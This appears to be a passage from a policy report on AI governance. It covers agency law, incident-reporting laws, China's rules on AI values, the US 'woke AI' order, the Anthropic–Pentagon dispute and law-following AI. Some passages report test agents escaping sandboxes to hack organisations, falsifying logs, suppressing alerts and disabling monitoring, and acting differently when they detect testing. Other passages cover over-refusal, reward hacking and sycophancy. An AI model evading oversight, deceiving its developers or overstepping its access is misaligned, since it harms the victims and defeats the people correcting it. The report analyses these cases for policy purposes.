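Agency law also protects people who deal with an agent, because they need to know whom the agent represents. Riedl and Desai think computer science has largely neglected this. If a government agency such as Services Australia finds an intruder in its logs, it cannot complain to the right company unless it can tell whose agent the intruder was.

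### Why these tools work poorly on software

Agency law controls human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three are much less effective when the agent is a program.

A bonus or a share of the profits works because people want money, which software by default does not. Developers could train a program to value its own money, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because of incompetence rather than bad motives, and better incentives do not fix incompetence. The 2026 break-ins do not fit that diagnosis very well, because the agents were competent enough to break in and the failures were in the objective and the barriers around it.

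Monitoring is difficult because agents work quickly and in enormous numbers. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, more than people could have read. A company can use other AI systems as monitors, but these may share the faults of the systems they watch. Kolt notes that software can at least keep a detailed record of everything it does, though the Hugging Face agents falsified some of their records. In October OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

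But monitoring is useful. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches training runs as they happen and that an alarm goes off if a model misuses the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, as a result, the company told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

The analogy with human agents fails on enforcement. A principal can dismiss a human agent, a court can fine or imprison him, and his reputation suffers. A developer can shut down a program if somebody notices the problem and the program cannot resist, but fines and disgrace do not deter it. In the courier example, the agent who overspends owes $50, but software has no money to pay. If courts ruled only that a break-in was outside the agent's authority, the victim would have nobody to sue. The law therefore has to hold the company responsible.

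### What developers must report

In September 2025, California passed the first American law on "frontier" models, the most advanced AI models. SB 53 covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. As Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

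New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents. New York also requires developers to register and lets its regulator write detailed rules, whereas California's agencies can only recommend changes for the legislature to make (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The table compares the duties to report incidents.

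| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Much the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
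| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
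| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two states mostly require developers to provide information. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for this, because publishing a plan does not show that a company can carry it out. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. The law is slightly stronger than the criticism suggests, since a company can be fined for breaking its own published framework, but the company decides how demanding that framework is.

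Illinois tried to close part of this gap in 2026 with SB 315. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. California's SB 813 lets companies choose whether to hire a verifier.

The EU rules go furthest. Providers of models with systemic risk must report incidents, test their models, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model directly, require the provider to reduce a risk, and order the provider to restrict the model or take it off the European market. California's attorney general has to ask a court for comparable measures.

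### The deadlines applied to the Medicare breach

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. The table counts each deadline from 12 August, although under New York's standard the period might have started earlier, when OpenAI first had good reason to suspect a breach. For the EU, the table uses the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

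| Rule | Report due | How late a report on 10 September would have been | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 15 days | 27 August | 14 days | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was in prospect |
| New York: 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days | No, because the act was not in force, and its threshold is similar |
| EU code: 5 days | 17 August | 24 days | Probably not, because the model was unreleased and the harm was slight and outside the EU |
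| OpenAI's later notice to New South Wales: 48 hours | 14 August | 27 days | This was voluntary |

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach. The thresholds exist because an office that received a report of every minor incident might miss the serious ones. But minor incidents can reveal the faults that later cause serious ones, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.

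The Hugging Face attack is a closer case under SB 53. Agents that falsify their logs are arguably deceiving their developer, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) concludes from the July attack that the law was too narrow. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A reporting deadline would have made little difference anyway, because OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly within about a day of tracing it.

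Even if New York's deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have cut only 26 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know it had anything to report, so a duty to monitor would have helped more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI proposed such a duty in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose confidential information.

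The American laws also send the report to the wrong place for this purpose. *SB 53* sends it to California's emergency office and exempts it from the state's public records law. OpenAI could have met the deadline without Services Australia learning of the incident. The victim has the greatest need to know, because it can close the security gap and check what else an intruder has taken.

OpenAI was not responsible for all of the delay. The prime minister's office first heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email, partly because the agency rated the incident as low impact and partly because the email had gone to a general inbox. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting. If it makes reporting mandatory, it should name a single office to receive reports at any hour and require the developer to also tell the affected organisation.

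### California turns to older law

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta could therefore sue without relying on SB 53. He alleges that, before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment, and says the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

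The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state subpoenaed the company in September and says it has not answered detailed questions. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has added. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

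Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than OpenAI says it spends on its review in half a day. Counting each of the 700 agents instead would bring the total to $1.75 million. Bonta's other demands matter much more. He wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, monitor its models and test them in secure environments. A judge could check whether OpenAI monitors and isolates its models far more easily than whether models are aligned with human values, as the eight states suing over ChatGPT demand.

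The nuisance claim faces the same doubts as in those suits, though it may be somewhat stronger here because a break-in at another company is closer to a public danger than a private conversation is. The deception claim has the same weakness as in those suits, which is that a company can reduce its exposure by promising less about its testing.

### Pauses and promises

Developers have also stopped work without a legal order. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, suspended outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing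 the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

These pauses were costly and came sooner than any court or regulator could have acted. They are good evidence that the companies want the failures fixed. But each company chose when to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume, and a rival that kept going would have gained an advantage. The lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws therefore urged the companies in September to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development, with outside checks on whether the companies follow it.

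President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still have some legal effect, because a company that advertises its adherence and then ignores the accord may be deceiving the public, which state and federal consumer protection laws already prohibit.

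The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal version of that law. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The commission can compel companies to produce documents, and those documents could reveal incidents that no reporting law covers.

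### Federal and state power

The states wrote their laws because Congress had not passed one. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have argued that dozens of state laws would overburden the industry, and have pressed for a federal law to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order cannot repeal those laws, which only Congress or a court can override.

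The complaint about regulatory burdens has some basis in the case of incident reports. From January 2027, a developer with a serious incident may have to tell New York within three days, California within fifteen days and the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the three define incidents differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, the cost of reporting is trivial next to what it spends searching its own records. A common form would also solve most of the problem. California's SB 53 allows the state to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but no such rule exists yet.

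OpenAI's position has moved since August, when it described SB 53 as an "important foundation". In September it called for mandatory national regulation. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, because Congress has been deadlocked for years over data protection as well as AI. On 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

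A single federal law with a duty to monitor agents and warn anyone whose systems they break into would be better than three state laws without that duty. A federal ban on state AI laws that didn't replace them would remove the few reporting duties that exist. Victims would then have to rely on developers choosing to tell them, as one did when it emailed Services Australia.

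## Governments that prescribe a model's values: China and the United States

Most of the laws that apply to TikTok, X and OpenAI require companies to prevent certain harms but let them decide what their systems should value. A government can also choose those values itself. China requires chatbots offered to its public to uphold official values, and a national standard sets out how to test them. The United States has no such general rule, but in July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. In LaCroix's terms, both governments act on the objectives axis. The US government is already a principal of the systems it buys, whereas China makes itself a principal of every public chatbot in the country.

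### China's duty to uphold socialist values

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 4 requires the covered services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, harmony, patriotism and friendship. It also prohibits inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The government has since added separate rules for human-like companion services.

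The first draft of China's generative AI rules was stricter. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the draft would have required a government review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version limits the review to services offered to the public and drops those fines, though other laws still provide penalties. It also calls for companies to take effective measures rather than achieve perfect results.

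Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Guha and colleagues would call this registration, but it works more like licensing, because the provider needs the regulator to accept the filing.

An engineer cannot tell from the phrase "core socialist values" what to test. A technical committee addressed this in 2024 with a document. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes that document as the benchmark for the Article 17 assessment. A fuller national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose chatbots it covers, and a research institute of the Ministry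 of Public Security.

### How a provider is tested

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them count as violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine more concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or health. The rest include breaches of copyright and privacy, defamation, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A European regulator would recognise much of this list. In the tests, the duty to uphold values is mostly a ban on certain outputs.

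The provider must first write at least 2,000 test questions that might draw out a risky answer, including at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others. It must also write 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and update all of them every month. Testers then take random samples of these questions.

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
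|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions for each check | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
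| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, national image and heroes. An answer that harmed the national image would count against the model in the test of risky questions, so the safest response is a favourable one. In an example from *DeepSeek for healthcare*, researchers asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, and DeepSeek's model supported the suppression of protesting parents and defended restrictions on press coverage. A single answer cannot establish that regulation was the cause.

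The pass marks are lenient in one respect, because the tests pool all the risks into one rate. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 risky questions and includes only the minimum of 400 on the eight core-values risks. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of these. A model that gives unacceptable answers to half of them, and to no other questions, scores about 90 per cent and can pass. The refusal test allows 15 mistakes in 300. If 20 of the 500 questions concern subversion, about 12 will be in the sample, and a model could answer all of them instead of refusing and still pass. New York's pooled hiring audits can hide bias in the same way.

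Chinese officials would presumably not tolerate such a chatbot for long, and they can test it themselves. But companies can learn only part of what officials will accept by reading the standard. Its translators, at Georgetown University's CSET, also question how enforceable its stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### What happens to the answers

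*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how models from China and from other countries answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused much more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed for less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets cannot fully explain it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than where the model came from.

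Training data could still explain much of this difference, because a model trained on a censored internet might give censored answers even if no regulator ever tested it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to the cause by comparing each of ten models with itself. In one experiment, they kept a political request the same and changed only whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. In another, they varied whether the request would help people organise and whether it supported or opposed the government.

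The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the same request when it concerned China. Refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on which side it supported, so the models often refused to help with a peaceful pro-government rally. This pattern fits the interests of the Chinese state better than it fits general caution. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors leave up much harsh criticism, from which rulers can learn what is going wrong, and concentrate on posts that could bring people together.

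The models were less selective than those censors. They refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising, although they could distinguish it from calls to organise. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company has good reason to make its model refuse too much, since it takes the blame for any prohibited answer that gets through. The standard's 5 per cent limit on unnecessary refusals should discourage this, but a provider writes the test questions itself and can leave out those its model is likely to refuse.

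This design rules out general caution as an explanation better than it rules out training data. Chinese text about protests in China differs from Chinese text about protests in France, so the data alone could produce some of the gap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the effect of regulation. A stronger test would compare versions of one model from before and after a rule took effect, or the version a company offers in China with the one it offers abroad.

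Not every refusal is censorship, either. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but some of the refusals it counted came from models that did not recognise the person. Claude and GPT refused more often when the researchers asked in Chinese.

Regulation and censored data probably both contribute. Either way, the effects reach users outside China. Liu and colleagues found the gap between Chinese models and others even in open-weight models. A company in Brazil that builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model may therefore pass on the Chinese government's restrictions to customers who have no say in Chinese politics.

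### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means being truthful and prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

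The order's main example of an ideology to avoid is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it mentions an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in pictures. Some research also supported the wider complaint about ideological bias. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reports that most of the 24 chatbots it tested came out left of centre on 11 political orientation tests. Those models are now old, and a questionnaire is a crude guide to how a chatbot answers an official's questions about tax law.

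The order applies to government purchasing and not to the private sector, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes. The order allows for technical limitations and makes exceptions for national security systems. The Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

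The guidance came in December 2025, about three weeks late. It relies mainly on documents that agencies request from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary of how it trained and tested the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may ask for more, such as bias test results. Vendors can also show neutrality by disclosing the standing instructions they give the model. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

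Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance sets no minimum number of test questions and no pass rate. An official can learn from the documents what a developer told its model to do, but not how often the model's answers lean one way. A model may lean without its developer intending it, just as OpenAI did not intend its model to be sycophantic.

A numerical test would need an agreed definition of neutrality, and the two principles can conflict. If an official asks whether human activity is warming the climate, a truthful answer is yes, although the question divides the American parties. If the official asks whether the government should tax carbon, a neutral answer sets out the main positions. Many policy questions mix facts and values, so two honest assessors could easily mark the same answer differently.

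### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wants AI vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their services. In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to include a clause allowing this in every contract for AI services. Anthropic would not accept the clause for its model, Claude.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was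 not written to address. A developer probably knows more than its customer about how reliable its model is. The claim that the law is inadequate is a political judgement, which a company has no special authority to make for everyone else.

The two limits were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. In that sense the dispute was about how the model was used rather than its values. But developers also train models to refuse certain tasks, and the department did not want a supplier to have a veto over its work. This was a legitimate concern. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

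On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside their military work. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that she rejected the government's argument that speech connected with contract talks is not protected. She also stressed that Hegseth's department may choose whatever AI vendor it likes.

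In a parallel case under a different statute, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the department's designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that the department considered authorised. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the test under the statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think the statute covered a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its restrictions.

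On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

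### Buying conditions and rules for everyone

Governments, like other customers, can specify what they want to buy. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer factual questions without advocacy is not censoring anyone, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to somebody else. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position on similar grounds, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a military that depends on an AI system cannot let the vendor keep control over lawful uses.

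The argument is persuasive as long as the vendor risks only the sale. Anthropic's main defence agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the company's evidence, the designation threatened contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because it also scared off other customers. In terms of the deterrence condition, the government had added a much larger sanction to an ordinary refusal to buy. Hegseth had also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. A company facing either threat is no longer free to decline the business.

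American constitutional law draws a similar line. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups taking federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme the government was paying for. A narrower condition can still affect everyone indirectly if a developer would rather train one model for all customers than a separate one for the government. This is not inevitable, since Anthropic maintained separate models for national security customers.

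A law requiring every chatbot in the United States to be ideologically neutral would face a much bigger obstacle, the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that a state could not compel schoolchildren to salute the flag. In a 2024 case about social media feeds, it said that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. A legislature might still try, because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech, as the Setzer case showed. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating free speech, so a Chinese company has no comparable way to challenge the duty to uphold socialist values.

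### Whose choice is legitimate

Supporters of prescription can fairly point out that somebody chooses a model's values anyway. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The results differed between China, Russia, Arabic-speaking countries and the West, and American models differed among themselves on progressive values. Rozado moved a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum with a modest amount of extra training data. A developer that does nothing about its model's politics is therefore still making a choice, and its customers may never learn what that choice was.

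An elected government has a better claim to choose a model's values than a company's engineers do, because voters can remove it. It can also publish its rules and apply them equally to every company. Anyone can read the pass marks in China's standard, but publication is not enough, because people must also be able to dispute a rule and replace those who made it. A government that limits what chatbots can say about its own record, or how they can help citizens to organise, makes it harder for citizens to object to those limits.

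This objection is much stronger against China than against the United States, where the order covers only federal purchases and companies can sue. But the American government is also defining neutrality in disputes it takes part in. The order uses a doctrine held by the administration's opponents as its example of bias, and does not single out any doctrine held by its supporters. Another president could revoke the order and name a different doctrine. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Congress could make the rule more stable by passing a statute, but that would not make "ideological" easier to define.

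Letting developers choose a model's values has some advantages over letting governments prescribe them. Different companies can offer different values, users can switch between them, and no company can prosecute its critics. But there are only a few leading developers, and the public doesn't elect them. Developers can also change their minds, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development in the same month that it refused to give up its two limits.

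The two limits would have protected Americans who had no part in the contract, but only a company insisted on them. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If AI should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, Congress should prohibit that use. A statute would bind the department whichever vendor it chose, and it would not require anyone to decide what political views a chatbot should express.

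Governments have a stronger case for prescribing a model's conduct where nearly everyone agrees, as they do in opposing sexual images of children, or where an official can check an answer against the facts. On contested values, neither winning an election nor owning the model seems enough by itself to justify deciding how it should behave, which is a reason to consult the people affected.

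## Training AI systems to follow the law

The laws discussed so far bind the companies and public bodies behind AI systems. Engineers could also train an AI system itself to follow the rules that a person doing the same work would have to obey. Some of the system's values would then come from statutes and court decisions, which no developer can rewrite alone.

### How law fills the gaps in an instruction

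A reward function is the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to a contract. No contract can cover every event, because the parties fail to foresee some, find others too expensive to write down, and leave out others that no court could verify. Designers of reward functions face similar difficulties. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, even with more careful drafting.

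Contracts between people are incomplete, but they work because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The robot earns a dollar for each box, and it can move 60 boxes an hour by going straight through the vase or 50 by going around it. The straight route earns more, so the robot breaks the vase. A worker on the same pay would go around. If the vase is worth $200 and she expects to pay for it, taking the straight route would leave her with a $140 loss after an hour. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows how a court or her next employer would judge her for breaking one.

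Office work has the same kind of gaps. Suppose an American landlord tells an AI agent to find a tenant by Friday at the highest rent it can get.

| What the instruction leaves open | What the law adds |
|---|---|
| How to describe the flat | No false statements about its size or condition |
| Whom to turn away | Nobody because of race, religion or disability, or in most cases because they have children |
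| How much to charge | Whatever a tenant will pay, unless local law caps the rent |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can predict what a community would punish and count the predicted disapproval against an action. They do not propose programming every norm into a machine, because norms depend too much on context. If the boxes hold medical equipment that an injured patient needs at once, for example, few people will care about the vase. The 2018 proposal was a conjecture and a research programme, without a working system.

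### Rules, methods and models

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods, and describes three ways of doing it.

The most direct way to train an AI system to obey the law is to use legal rules as the values it learns. The landlord's AI agent would then follow housing law as if it were a human letting agent, whether or not the statute applies to software.

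Legal methods of interpretation could help when an instruction is vague. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs an anonymous account. The instruction does not settle whether combining public facts invades someone's privacy. A lawyer would look at how earlier cases were decided and ask what the instruction was for. If the company wanted to protect people from exposure, the chatbot should not identify the account's owner just because each clue is public.

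Legal concepts can also guide the design of AI systems. An assistant that makes payments could keep to the limits that agency law sets for human agents. It could also be required to disclose any conflict of interest, as trustees and company directors are.

Kolt and colleagues regard legal alignment as a minimum standard. A system that obeys the law may still behave badly, but they think a safe and ethical system should normally obey it.

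### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse to break the law in doing so. The paper calls a loyal agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

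A limit of this kind differs from the cost that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, because a large enough gain can outweigh a cost. If lying about the flat would bring in $3,000 and the agent counts a lie as a $2,000 cost, it will lie. Under a strict limit, it would choose the best lawful option, however much the lie would earn. But an agent will often be unsure what is lawful, so somebody must decide how much risk of illegality is too much. An agent that refused at a 1 per cent risk would be far less useful than one that refused only at 30 per cent.

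O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's moral values mainly because law has a better claim to legitimacy. When a developer's values lead a model to override a lawful request, users can reasonably ask who chose those values. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that law has practical advantages because it comes from a small set of recognised sources, is usually more precise than morality, and has procedures for settling disputes about its meaning.

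The case for training AI systems to follow the law is strongest in government, because fines and lawsuits do little to restrain officials, and an AI agent does not fear prison or disgrace as an official might. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an agent that applied the Social Security Act might have refused to calculate debts from average income. But the government kept relying on averages until late 2019, so an agent that deferred to its department would have sent the debt letters. An agent that instead trusted its own reading of the law could stop a lawful programme nationwide if that reading was wrong.

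A better design might have the agent suspend the disputed step, record its reasons and refer the question to a tribunal outside the department. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult lawyers in hard cases, but consulting the department's lawyers would not have been enough here, because the department left inconvenient legal advice in draft.

### Letter and spirit

If a rule forbids landlords to ask applicants whether they have children, an agent that follows only the wording could ask what car they drive and favour owners of two-seaters. The rule would then be another proxy, which the agent could satisfy while defeating the rule's purpose.

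Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that O'Keefe and colleagues face a dilemma. Agents that follow the letter of the law will find loopholes, while agents that follow its spirit must work out what each rule is for, which requires moral and social judgement. In her view, following the spirit "collapses back into value alignment", the contested task that law was supposed to avoid.

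Training an AI system to follow the law still requires value judgements, but narrower ones. Judges disagree about whether to follow a statute's ordinary meaning or its purpose, and a developer would have to choose between these methods or let the model choose. But an agent trying to work out why a legislature protected families can consult the statute, past cases and legislative debates, and a court can correct its answer. An agent told only to "be fair" has much less guidance, and the developer usually makes the final decision.

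Hernandez Delgado's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model might learn to obey the law only when someone seems to be checking. She points to experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and behaved better as a result. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that current training methods cannot guarantee that a model will follow the law or any other set of constraints. The problem applies equally to training on moral values, so it is no reason to prefer them, but it does undermine any claim that training a model to follow the law is technically easier.

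### Training on a written specification

Developers already train models on written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The training resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that people, or another AI model, judge the answers by how well they follow the rules. A developer could add the rule against rejecting families as tenants to such a document and include landlords' requests in the training.

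A model can also consult the text of the law when it answers. The developer puts the relevant rules in the model's instructions or gives it a tool for searching statutes, and the model reasons about how they apply before it acts. A separate filter can then check the proposed action. Consulting the text makes it easier to keep up with changes in the law. If a city caps rents, the developer can update the text the same day, whereas retraining takes longer and usually costs more. But the text helps only if the model acts on it, and earlier tests of sycophancy found models that gave in to a false claim after writing the correct answer in their reasoning.

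Some of the documents developers write to guide AI behavior already draw on legal texts. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's original constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. But they find that such documents give much less guidance than law does. OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates a principle such as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios, while courts have applied discrimination law to many real disputes. Developers could use those decisions as training examples, though they would have to update them as courts overruled old cases.

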